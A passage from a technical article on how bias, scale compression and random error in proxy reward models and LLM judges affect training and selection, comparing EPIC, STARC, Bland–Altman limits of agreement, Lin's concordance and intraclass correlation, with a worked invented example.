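e^((a + bT) / β) = e^(a / β) × e^(T / (β / b))

The factor e^(a / β) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so dividing by Z(x) removes it. The bias a therefore has no effect on the policy, even if it varies from prompt to prompt. The slope b does have an effect, because training on the proxy with a penalty of β gives the same policy as training on true quality with a penalty of β/b.

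Suppose the starting policy's responses to a prompt have the invented example's distribution of quality, with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and β is 4. For a normal distribution, training on true quality raises the mean by the variance divided by β, which is 4 / 4 = 1, to 6. Training on the proxy, with its slope of 0.6, raises it only to 5.6, as if β had been 6.67. Lowering β to 2.4 would bring the mean back to 6. A developer who tunes β from the results will correct for the slope without knowing it, but one who copies β from a project with a different reward model may train far too little or too much. If the developer instead sets a maximum KL divergence, as Aouad and colleagues do in their analysis, the slope also has no effect, because for any positive b, the same policy within that limit has the highest average P and the highest average a + bP.

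The formula describes the ideal end point of training, but the individual steps behave similarly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual family of training algorithms, where a response's reward is taken relative to the policy's current average reward. Adding a constant to every reward raises both equally, so the constant cancels. Multiplying every reward by a slope multiplies the size of each update, much like changing the learning rate. Gao and colleagues still expected their rescaling to make little or no difference to training, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the scale of the loss.

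### Uses that need the numbers

A shared scale matters most clearly when a developer uses a cut-off, such as keeping only responses that score above 7. In the invented example, the gold score has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.24, so 7 is 0.89 standard deviations above the mean and 18.6% of responses pass. The proxy has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.34, so 7 is 1.49 standard deviations above the mean and only 6.8% pass. The proxy's cut-off would have to be 6.2 to pass 18.6%. A fixed bias matters too, because adding one point to every proxy score would raise the proxy's pass rate from 6.8% to 22.8%.

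Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether cut-offs carry over between sets of real responses. For each of six open reward models, they found the score that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. In the other part, the same cut-offs kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, they kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. HelpSteer2's responses come from different sources and may be better, so the increase may not all be error, but the cut-offs no longer selected the top 30%.

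A proxy with a compressed scale can reverse a ranking when a developer adds its scores to another reward. Suppose the developer adds a quality score to a safety score. Response A has a true quality of 8 and a safety score of 5, while response B has 5 and 7, so A wins by 13 to 12. The proxy's expected quality scores are 6.8 for A and 5 for B, so B wins by 12 to 11.8 because the compressed scale gives quality less weight than the developer intended. A fixed bias cancels in this comparison because both responses receive it once. It wouldn't cancel if the developer scored every step of a solution and added up the steps. A judge that scored each step half a point too high would give a 20-step solution 10 extra points and a 10-step solution only 5.

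Comparisons of scores across prompts depend on a constant for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine. When a developer scores responses to thousands of prompts and keeps the top 30% for further training, a constant that varies by prompt moves all of one prompt's responses up or down the list. A bias that is the same for every prompt doesn't change which responses are kept. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, and essentially none of the variance in the human ratings.

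Subtracting each prompt's average score, the obvious way to remove per-prompt constants, made selection worse on HelpSteer, where human ratings vary between prompts. The researchers subtracted each model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves the order within every prompt unchanged. The average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest falls were in models trained on pairwise preferences. Their training objective did not determine the constants, yet the models had somehow learned constants that helped to pick out the better-rated prompts.

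A further experiment compared small models that differed only in whether the training penalty included errors in each prompt's average. At the larger of two sizes, the models without that part of the penalty ordered pairs within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts had ratings 0.118 points lower. Developers usually compare reward models by within-prompt accuracy, which would have led them to choose the wrong model for selecting across prompts. Whether this matters in practice is less certain, because a preliminary comparison found no difference between policies fine-tuned on centred and uncentred selections.

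Finally, scale matters for the averages that developers report. If training raises the average true quality from 5 to 7, the gold average should rise by 2 points, but the invented proxy's average would rise by only 1.2, from 5 to 6.2. Reporting the improvement instead of the level removes a fixed bias but doesn't correct the slope.

| Use of the proxy | Fixed bias | Proportional bias (b above 0) |
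|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect |
| Training with a set penalty β | No effect | Acts like a penalty of β/b |
| Training with a set maximum KL divergence | No effect | No effect |
| Cut-off | Changes how many pass | Changes how many pass |
| Sum of several rewards | Matters if the number of terms varies | Changes the weights |
| Selection across prompts | Matters if it varies by prompt | Matters if it varies by prompt |
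| Reported average | Shifts the level | Distorts the level and the gains |

### Differential bias

The table has no column for differential bias because this bias can do harm in every row. Suppose the invented proxy gives long responses an extra point. A long response of quality 6 now has an expected score of 2 + 3.6 + 1 = 6.6, and a short one of quality 7 has 6.2, so best-of-n will tend to return the worse response. The proxy's compression is harmless in best-of-n by itself, but it makes the bias more harmful. With a slope of 0.6, one extra point on the proxy's scale outweighs up to 1.67 points of true quality. In the training example with β = 4, the extra point would make long responses 28% more likely relative to short ones that were equally good and equally likely before training.

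If a proxy gives long responses an extra point, recentring and rescaling its scores can't correct the error, because they treat long and short responses alike. The extra point is harmless only when every response being compared is long, because it then adds the same amount to each score.

A good fit to the preference data doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who don't give every comparison their full attention and partly fall back on defaults. It proves that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers. The resulting reward model fits the raters' choices but misorders pairs whenever the difference in format outweighs the difference in quality. If the same kind of rater supplies the gold standard, the proxy and the gold standard will share the bias, and comparing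 them won't reveal it.

### EPIC and STARC

Because many differences between rewards are harmless, some researchers have tried to define a distance that excludes them. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). In their setting, an agent repeatedly takes an action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

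This setting has one more harmless transformation, called potential shaping. Assign any value Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Over a long episode, the additions cancel except for the one that depends on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so the best policy stays the same. EPIC removes potential shaping and then compares what is left:

1. Replace each reward with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions and E is the average over them.
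2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 for a perfect correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one.

When a language model writes one response to a prompt, the prompt is the state, the response is the action and nothing comes afterwards, so γ is 0. EPIC then amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating the remainders. This is a within-prompt correlation in another form, so it depends on spread in the same way. The invented proxy's distance from the gold standard is 0.32 if true quality has a standard deviation of 2 among the responses to each prompt, and 0.50 if the standard deviation is 1.

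Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits regret, the amount of gold reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the gold standard. The limit is only useful if the sample covers the steps that the optimised policies will take. To test this, they built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the paths of an expert agent, so someone who checked it only on expert behaviour would have considered it almost perfect. The distance was 0.017 on random wandering and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

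Step 1 also has a problem when the reward is learned. It uses the rewards of randomly combined states and actions, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that many of these combinations lie outside the reward model's training data, where its scores may be inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of the same action, then divides each reward by its overall size before measuring how far apart the two are. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a low worst-case regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would look acceptable under one reward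 but cause a large loss under the other. EPIC gives neither guarantee for regret measured this way. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

Skalse and colleagues also make a good argument against comparing rewards by their numerical difference. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes it numerically far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are nearly equal but rank policies in opposite orders. The argument is decisive for rewards without a natural unit. It has less force when both scores use the same rubric and the responses vary widely in quality, because two scores that are close on every response then can't rank the good and bad ones in opposite orders.

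EPIC and STARC discard information that many uses need. If the invented proxy and gold standard had no random errors, their distance would be zero on both measures, yet a cut-off of 7 would pass 15.9% of responses by the gold score and 4.8% by the proxy. Training on each with the same β would also produce different policies. For single responses, EPIC subtracts each prompt's average, the same kind of step that lowered the quality of the selected responses on HelpSteer.

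## How far apart are the two scores on a single response?

The simplest way to measure disagreement between a judge model and a human panel using the same rubric is to subtract one score from the other. The result is in points, so a developer can compare it with the size of error that would change a decision. Evaluations of judges often leave this step out. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists correlation, the rate of agreement, and Cohen's kappa (which adjusts that rate for chance) as widely reported measures, but none of these gives the size of a typical gap.

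Medical researchers usually measure the gap with Bland–Altman analysis, which Bland and Altman proposed as the replacement for correlation.

### Two peak-flow meters

Bland and Altman demonstrated the method in 1986 on peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives on a large meter and a mini version of it. He chose them to cover a wide range, so the data illustrate the method and aren't evidence about the two meters in general. The analysis has four steps:

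1. For each person, subtract one reading from the other, and also take the average of the two.
2. Plot the differences against the averages, and look for a trend or for scatter that changes along the scale.
3. If there is neither, calculate the mean difference, d, and the standard deviation of the differences, s.
4. Calculate the limits of agreement, d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between these limits.

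Four of the 17 volunteers had these readings, in litres per minute:

| Large meter | Mini meter | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | 512 | −18 | 503 |
| 442 | 380 | +62 | 411 |
| 423 | 350 | +73 | 386.5 |
| 178 | 259 | −81 | 218.5 |

Over the 17 people, the mean difference was only −2.1, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 up to 2 and got limits of −79.7 and 75.5. They considered gaps of this size unacceptable for clinical use, even though the two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94.

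Another 17 volunteers would have produced somewhat different limits. The standard error of the mean difference is √(s²/n), or 9.4 here. The standard error of each limit is larger, about √(3s²/n) or 16.3, because a limit also depends on s, which is itself an estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from −114.3 to −45.1 for the lower limit and from 40.9 to 110.1 for the upper one. Even at the most favourable ends of those intervals, −45.1 and 40.9, the discrepancies are considerable.

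The same paper compares a pulse oximeter, a non-invasive device for measuring oxygen in the blood, with another monitor. The oximeter read lower by an average of 0.42 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, so the bias was probably real. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8, which Bland and Altman considered close enough for doctors to use the oximeter. For the peak-flow meters, the confidence interval for the mean difference included zero, so anyone who had tested only for a nonzero mean difference would have rejected the oximeter and accepted the peak-flow meter, which was unsuitable.

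### What the zero average hid

In the invented example, the proxy and the gold standard both average 5, so the mean of P − G is zero. The spread follows from the variances and covariance:

Var(P − G) = 1.8 + 5 − 2 × 2.4 = 2

The standard deviation of the differences is 1.41, so the limits of agreement are ±2.77. Two human raters who are both as good as the gold standard, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1, would have the same limits, because the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 = 2. Judged by its limits alone, the proxy is as good as a second human rater.

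In the plot, the difference between the proxy and gold scores falls as their average rises. The covariance between the difference and the average is half the gap between the two variances, (1.8 − 5) / 2 = −1.6. The variance of the average is (1.8 + 5 + 2 × 2.4) / 4 = 2.9. A regression of differences on averages therefore has a slope of −1.6 / 2.9 = −0.55, and the limits around that line are about ±2.07. When the two scores average 2, the proxy's score is typically 1.66 points above the gold score, with limits of −0.42 and 3.73. When they average 8, it is typically 1.66 points below. The regression line for the two human raters would be flat.

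The flat limits of ±2.77 do contain 95% of the differences overall, but not at every level of quality:

| True quality | Average of P − G | Differences within ±2.77 | Differences within ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.6 | 84% | 63% |
| 3 | +0.8 | 95% | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 98% | 91% |
| 7 | −0.8 | 95% | 84% |
| 9 | −1.6 | 84% | 63% |

The mean difference of zero also depends on which responses were scored. If a better policy wrote responses with an average quality of 8, the mean difference would be 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −1.2. Borga (2022), in *Investigating the agreement between methods of different precision*, similarly warns that when the bias has a trend, limits from the general population don't hold for patients with high blood pressure.

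Bland and Altman found a pattern like the invented proxy's in two tests for fat in human milk. One test read too high on low-fat samples and too low on high-fat ones. Bland and Altman replaced the horizontal limits with a slanting band (Silveira, Vieira and Siqueira, 2023, *Accuracy, precision, and agreement statistical tests*).

### Small average errors and large individual ones

Even without a trend, the mean difference can be near zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026), native speakers graded 302 answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. An answer earned points for required content and lost points for errors, and its score was a percentage of the points available. Five models also graded the answers, but none graded answers from its own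 company's model.

| Judge | Mean signed error (percentage points) | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |

Grok 4.3 has the second-smallest signed error but the largest absolute error, because it scored some answers far higher than the expert did and others far lower. If the errors were normally distributed, the limits of agreement calculated from these two measures would be about −30 and +34 percentage points for Grok 4.3, and about −26 and +24 for GPT-5.4, the best of the five.

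Some of this error comes from the experts. Only one expert graded each answer, and the researchers found that the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. The rubrics probably also caused some of the leniency that appears in the judges' signed errors. The experts wrote a penalty into the rubric only after finding the corresponding error in the answer. A judge that overlooked the error would score the answer too high, but no judge could score it too low by applying an undeserved penalty.

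### How large a difference is tolerable?

Whether limits of ±2.77 are acceptable depends on what the scores will be used for. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* lists setting acceptable limits in advance as one of its steps. This matters because a developer who has already paid for a judge and then sees limits of ±2.77 can easily persuade herself that a difference of 3 points is acceptable.

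The tolerance should depend on the decision the scores are used to make. Suppose a developer publishes answers that the proxy scores at 7 or more, and answers with a gold score below 5 cause harm. Then a proxy score more than 2 points too high is a serious error near the cut-off. The same error on an answer of quality 2 does no harm, because the developer would still reject the answer. *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement* (Taffé, 2022) describes a method that lets the tolerance vary with the true value and estimates the probability that a difference falls within it. With a constant tolerance of 2 points, that probability is 84% overall for the invented proxy, but ranges from 91% at quality 5 to 63% at qualities 1 and 9.

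A developer who reports only averages over many responses can accept wide limits of agreement. Across 400 independent responses, random differences with a standard deviation of 1.41 shift the average by only about 0.07 points. But a bias of half a point might be unacceptable, since averaging doesn't reduce it.

Disagreement between human graders may be too wide to use as a tolerance. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, three legal experts graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. If the differences were normally distributed around zero, the limits of agreement would be nearly ±5 points. The researchers also compared a panel of judge models with each expert in turn, to see which was closer to the average of the other two experts. The panel was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

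That is good evidence that the judges could replace one of these experts on similar answers. It doesn't establish that errors of this size are harmless, and a biased proxy can also do well on the same test. The invented proxy has a compressed scale, but it would still be closer than a human rater exactly half the time because its smaller random error offsets its bias.

The tolerance also determines how many responses the study needs. In the invented example, s² is 2, so with 100 responses the standard error of a limit is √(3 × 2 / 100) = 0.245, and the 95% confidence interval is ±0.48. Halving the interval takes four times as many responses, so 400 would give ±0.24, and an interval of ±0.1 would require about 2,300.

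*Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) bases the sample size on the confidence intervals of the limits and the tolerance set in advance. A proxy whose limits fall only just inside the tolerance takes many responses to validate. For example, if the tolerance is 3 points, limits of ±2.77 leave a margin of only 0.23. In a typical sample, the confidence intervals would fit inside the tolerance with about 440 responses, but a developer who wanted a good chance of this result would need more.

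### Several responses to one prompt

These standard errors are valid only if the differences are independent. A developer who scores five responses to each of 20 prompts has 100 differences, but a judge that misunderstands one prompt will probably misjudge all five responses to it.

Suppose a quarter of the variance in the differences comes from differences between prompts. With five responses per prompt, the variance of the mean difference then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2, so the 100 responses give only as much information about the mean as 50 independent ones. The confidence interval for the mean difference is ±0.39, rather than the ±0.28 from the simple formula.

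*Improvements in the application and reporting of advanced Bland-Altman methods of comparison* (2014) warns that treating grouped pairs as independent makes both the limits and their confidence intervals too narrow. With 20 prompts, this would mainly affect the confidence intervals and barely change the limits, but with two or three prompts, both would be too narrow. Brousseau and Martel (2026) reviewed 29 publications on repeated measurements and generally recommend limits that account for the grouping. One way is to fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variance between prompts and the variance within them separately, and calculate the limits from their sum. With a budget of 100 human ratings, 100 prompts with one response each will usually give more precise limits than 20 prompts with five.

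Averaging repeated scores makes two methods appear to agree more closely than their single scores do. When Bland and Altman averaged each volunteer's two readings on each meter, the standard deviation of the differences fell from 38.8 to 33.2 because some of the random error cancelled. They corrected for this and got 37.7 for single readings. Similarly, limits calculated from the average of three runs of a judge are too narrow for a developer who will run the judge only once.

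### Uneven spread and whole-number ratings

Sometimes the differences scatter more widely at one end of the scale. Bland and Altman give the example of two methods for measuring how fast heart muscle fibres shorten, whose differences scattered more widely at higher speeds. They took logarithms of both measurements, calculated the limits of agreement, and converted them back into ratios. In about 95% of cases, one measurement was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other.

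Logarithms and ratios rarely suit reward models, whose scores can be negative and have no fixed zero point. A more general remedy lets the width of the limits vary. One regression fits a line to the differences, and a second fits a line to the absolute values of the residuals. If the errors are normal, multiplying the second line by √(π/2), about 1.25, converts an average absolute error into a standard deviation. Taffé estimates spread in this way, following a similar approach by Bland and Altman.

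The spread can also depend on the kind of prompt. In Abdoli and colleagues' benchmark, all five judges had larger absolute errors on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Grok 4.3, for example, had an average error of 15.37 percentage points on cultural questions, compared with 10.59 on linguistic ones. A single pair of limits would be too narrow for cultural questions and too wide for linguistic ones.

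When a rating scale has fixed ends, two scores that average near either end can't be far apart, however bad the judge is. On a scale from 1 to 5, two ratings that average 4.5 can only be 4 and 5, while two that average 3 can be as far apart as 1 and 5. The judge also can't overrate a response that deserves a 5, so some downward trend at the top of the scale is unavoidable if it makes any errors there.

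Whole-number ratings cause another problem, because the limits usually fall between possible differences. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge and a group of five experts scored 135 examples on a five-level scale. The judge matched the experts' combined score on 90 examples, was one level off on 43, and was further off on two. If those two were two levels off and the errors balanced out, the limits would be about ±1.2. But no difference can equal 1.2, and the range covers 98.5% of the examples rather than the intended 95%. Here the counts are more informative than the limits, provided they include the direction of the errors.

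Many papers report only the share of ratings within one point. Burkert and colleagues prefer this measure to exact agreement for their five-point ratings because exact agreement on such a scale is usually low. Pairs of their judges gave the same score 59% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time, compared with 51% and 79% for pairs of their human annotators. This measure can mislead because it depends on how much of the scale people use. If every human rating is 3, 4 or 5, a judge that always answers 4 will be within one point every time. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* reports that its judge was within a point of the human average in most cases, but nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, so a judge that ignored the answers might have done about as well.

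### The dispute over the horizontal axis

Bland and Altman (1995) argue in *Comparing methods of measurement* that plotting the differences, P − G, against the gold score creates trends where none exist, even though the gold score seems a natural choice because people trust it. A random error that makes the gold score too high moves the point right and, by lowering P − G, also moves it down. An error that makes the gold score too low moves the point left and up. Together, these errors tilt the cloud of points downwards.

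With the two equally good human raters, the variance of each rater's scores is 4 + 1 = 5. The difference between their scores, second minus first, has a covariance of −1 with the first rater's score, so the slope of the difference against that score is −1 / 5 = −0.2. Someone who treated the first rater as the gold standard would conclude that the second overrates poor responses and underrates good ones. If they treated the second rater as the gold standard instead, they would conclude the same about the first. When the difference is plotted against the average of the two scores, the effects of the two raters' errors cancel and the slope is zero.

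Bland and Altman examined 200 pairs of blood-pressure readings, one from the finger and a standard one from the arm. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with the average of the two, so the direction of the apparent trend depended on which of these the difference was plotted against.

Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, defends the gold-standard axis when X is a reference method. The usual argument against it relies on random error in the reference, so it loses its force as that error approaches zero. The average then becomes the worse choice because it mixes the new method's errors into the horizontal axis. In a reply written with Bland and Altman, Mansournia, Waters and colleagues (2021), in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*,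 accuse Krouwer of generalising from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation. (They also answer Hopkins, who objects that the plot can make a properly calibrated predictor look biased.)

Borga shows that the two positions are compatible by replacing the plain average with a weighted one, in which each method's reading is weighted by the other method's random error variance. The weighted average equals the plain one when the error variances are equal, and is close to the reference reading when the reference has almost no error. In one simulation, there was no real trend but the methods had very unequal errors, and the ordinary plot showed a slope of 0.10. In another, the ordinary plot showed a slope of 0.01 when the real slope was −0.10. The weighted average gave the correct slope in both cases.

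Krouwer's situation, in which the reference has no random error, is more realistic for rewards than for blood pressure. The larger reward model that Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard has no random error if "gold" means only that model's output, so it is right to plot the difference between the two scores against the gold score. When the gold score comes from a single human rater, plotting the difference against the average of the two scores is safer.

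Borga's weights are harder to use for rewards because they require the random error of both scores. If a developer estimated a reward model's error by rescoring the same responses, the estimate would be zero, and Borga's formula would then plot the differences against the proxy's score. A usable estimate would require a second, separately trained reward model.

### Later criticisms

Patrick Taffé, a biostatistician at the University of Lausanne, has made a more general case against the standard Bland–Altman plot. The plot assumes that both methods have equal random error, and that this error and the bias are constant along the scale. In *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two methods has negligible error* (2022), Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues simulated a new method with an intercept of 7 and a slope of 0.75 and compared it with an almost perfect reference. The new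 method's true bias went from +0.75 at the bottom of the range to −5.5 at the top, but the Bland–Altman plot was practically flat.

This happened because the trend on the plot depends on the difference between the two methods' variances, which was almost zero. Compression reduced the spread of the new method's readings, but its large random error restored it, so both methods had a variance of about 52. The same could happen with the invented proxy. If its random error had a standard deviation of 1.89 instead of 0.6, its variance would be 5, like the gold standard's. The plot would then be flat, and the proxy would look less biased even though its slope was still 0.6.

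Taffé and colleagues recommend regressing the new method's readings, or the differences, on the reference when the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of the reference's error. In their simulation, this regression estimated a slope of 0.79, close to the true 0.75. Few human gold standards are that precise. In the invented example, the ratio is 4 for one rater, and averaging 25 raters with independent errors would raise it to 100. Regressing the proxy on one rater's scores would give a slope of 0.48 instead of 0.6. For noisier references, Taffé and colleagues advise repeating the measurements with at least one of the methods and using a more complex analysis.

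Bland and Altman acknowledged part of this in 1995, writing that unequal random errors can create a trend. They expected it to be noticeable only when one method is much noisier than the other, and they advised measuring everything at least twice. Altman and Bland, in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, also recall that they meant the plot to support the numerical summary, not to be the method itself. This is a fair defence of the limits of agreement, which describe how far apart two scores tend to be whatever the cause, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading proportional bias off the plot. In the invented example, a fifth of the covariance that produces the −0.55 slope comes from the gold standard's larger random error. Estimating the proxy's slope properly requires a method such as Deming regression, which allows for error in both scores.

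Silveira and colleagues object that the method is subjective, because researchers choose the tolerance and then inspect a graph. They also criticise the common misreading that two methods agree if most points lie inside the limits. Most points always fall inside them, because the limits come from the same differences.

Their alternative is three significance tests, for equal means, equal random errors and a relationship that follows the line of equality. Two methods that pass all three are "strictly equivalent". The 1986 peak-flow meters passed, with p-values between 0.48 and 0.67, although their readings could differ by nearly 80 litres per minute for the same person.

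The tests help locate a bias, but that verdict is a poor guide to whether a doctor can swap the meters. With 17 volunteers and so much scatter, the tests could have detected only a large bias, and two very noisy meters can pass all three if they are equally noisy. The tests also have an implicit tolerance, which is whatever bias the sample is too small to detect, so a researcher who recruited fewer volunteers would find it easier to declare the meters equivalent.

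## What does a single agreement coefficient tell?

A developer who has to choose among 50 judge models can't easily compare 50 plots and 50 pairs of limits, and will usually want one number per judge. An agreement coefficient provides that number. Like a correlation, it equals 1 for a perfect match, but here a perfect match means identical scores. Most of these coefficients have the same form:

coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

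The differences lie in how to measure disagreement and what counts as chance.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin introduced the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989, for scores on a continuous scale. Disagreement here is the average squared gap between the two scores. Chance is the average squared gap that would remain if the scores kept their means and variances but were uncorrelated, which is roughly what would happen if someone shuffled the proxy's scores among the responses. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives an equivalent formula:

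concordance = 2 × Cov(G, P) / (Var(G) + Var(P) + (difference in means)²)

In the invented example, the average squared gap is 2. After shuffling, it would be 5 + 1.8 = 6.8. The concordance is therefore 1 − 2 / 6.8 = 0.71.

Lin's coefficient is also the product of Pearson's r and a bias factor:

bias factor = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the proxy's standard deviation divided by the gold standard's, and u is the difference in means divided by the square root of the product of the two standard deviations. The invented proxy has v = 0.6 and u = 0, so its bias factor is 0.88 and its concordance is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.71. Adding one point to every proxy score raises u² to 1/3, which lowers the bias factor to 0.77 and the concordance to 0.62 but leaves r at 0.80.

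Buczinski describes v as a scale shift, or how far the slope is from the line of equality's. This interpretation holds only when random error makes up the same share of both scores' variance, as it does in the invented example. With the larger random error that flattened the Bland–Altman plot (a standard deviation of 1.89), the proxy would have v = 1 and a perfect bias factor of 1, despite its slope of 0.6. The concordance would fall to 0.48, but the fall would appear entirely in the correlation component.

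Very different proxies can also have the same concordance with the same gold standard:

| Proxy | Correlation | Bias factor | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented proxy | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Unbiased, with random error of standard deviation 1.53 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Always 2.04 points above the gold score | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Subtracting 2.04 from the last proxy's scores would make its agreement perfect, but no such shift would improve the second proxy's agreement. A paper that reports concordance should also report r and the bias factor, because they distinguish these two cases.

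### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) works for any number of raters who all score the same responses. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the response's own deviation from that mean, a constant bias for the rater, and noise. Each of the last three parts has a variance, and there are two ways to combine them:

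consistency ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(noise))

absolute-agreement ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(noise))

In the invented example with the extra point added to the proxy, the variance between responses is 2.4 (the covariance of the two scores), and the noise variance is 1 (half the variance of the differences). The two raters' averages are one point apart, so the variance between raters is 0.5. The consistency ICC is still 2.4 / 3.4 = 0.71, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.4 / 3.9 = 0.62. With two raters and many responses, the absolute-agreement ICC is nearly equal to Lin's coefficient.

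Consistency is enough for uses that need only the order of the scores, such as best-of-n sampling, but applying a cut-off to the scores requires absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction for people rating photographs.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both ICCs. They take a clearly larger consistency ICC to mean that the raters have different biases, and nearly equal ICCs to mean that bias is absent. The first inference is sound, but the second fails for proportional bias. Without the extra point, both ICCs of the invented proxy are 0.71, even though its scale is compressed. The model includes only one constant bias per rater, so a discrepancy that changes with quality is counted as noise.

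An absolute-agreement ICC can also hide large differences between particular raters. *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of medial elbow joint space width* reports an ICC of 0.872, which it calls good, for seven raters who measured a gap in the elbow joint on ultrasound images. But one rater's measurements averaged 2.54 mm and another's averaged 3.19 mm. A panel of judge models could have the same problem, which matters if a developer later replaces the panel with one of its members.

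Papers often don't state which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, counts ten ways to calculate an ICC. None of the reviewed studies that used an ICC stated which version it was.

The usual verbal labels are no more dependable. In the invented example, the concordance and both ICCs are 0.71. That value is "poor" on the concordance scale in *Comparing Two‐Dimensional Ellipsoid Model Variants in Estimating Three‐Dimensional Echocardiographic Right Ventricular Volume*, a study of dogs' hearts, "moderate" on the ICC scale in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, and "good" on the ICC scale in *Health status in routine clinical practice*. Comparing a judge's coefficient with what human raters achieve on the same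 task, as Han and colleagues do, is more informative than these labels.

### Spread again, and the probability of agreement

Concordance and the ICC penalise bias, but like correlation, they still depend on how much the responses differ. Chance disagreement grows with the spread of the scores, so the same errors look smaller in a more varied sample. The table shows the invented proxy, with its errors unchanged, on three sets of responses with the same average quality.

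| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation | Concordance | Scores within 1 point of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 39% |

The last column is the probability of agreement, which is the chance that the two scores on a response differ by no more than a tolerance c. If the differences have mean m and standard deviation s and follow a normal distribution, the probability is:

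Φ((c − m) / s) − Φ((−c − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For the middle row, m is 0, s is 1.41 and c is 1, which gives 52%. One extra point of fixed bias would lower it to 42%.

This probability is easier to use than the other numbers because its tolerance is in points. Vallejos reports a guideline that two methods are interchangeable if the probability is at least 95%. The invented proxy meets this guideline with a tolerance of 3 points (97%) but not with a tolerance of 2 (84%), so plotting the probability over several tolerances is useful.

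*Health status in routine clinical practice* describes the coverage probability, Lin's version of this measure, as independent of the range of the data. That is true only if the differences between scores are distributed the same way at every level of quality, and the invented proxy doesn't meet that condition. The fall in its coverage probability still reflects a real change, because the proxy and gold-standard scores are further apart in the wider sample.

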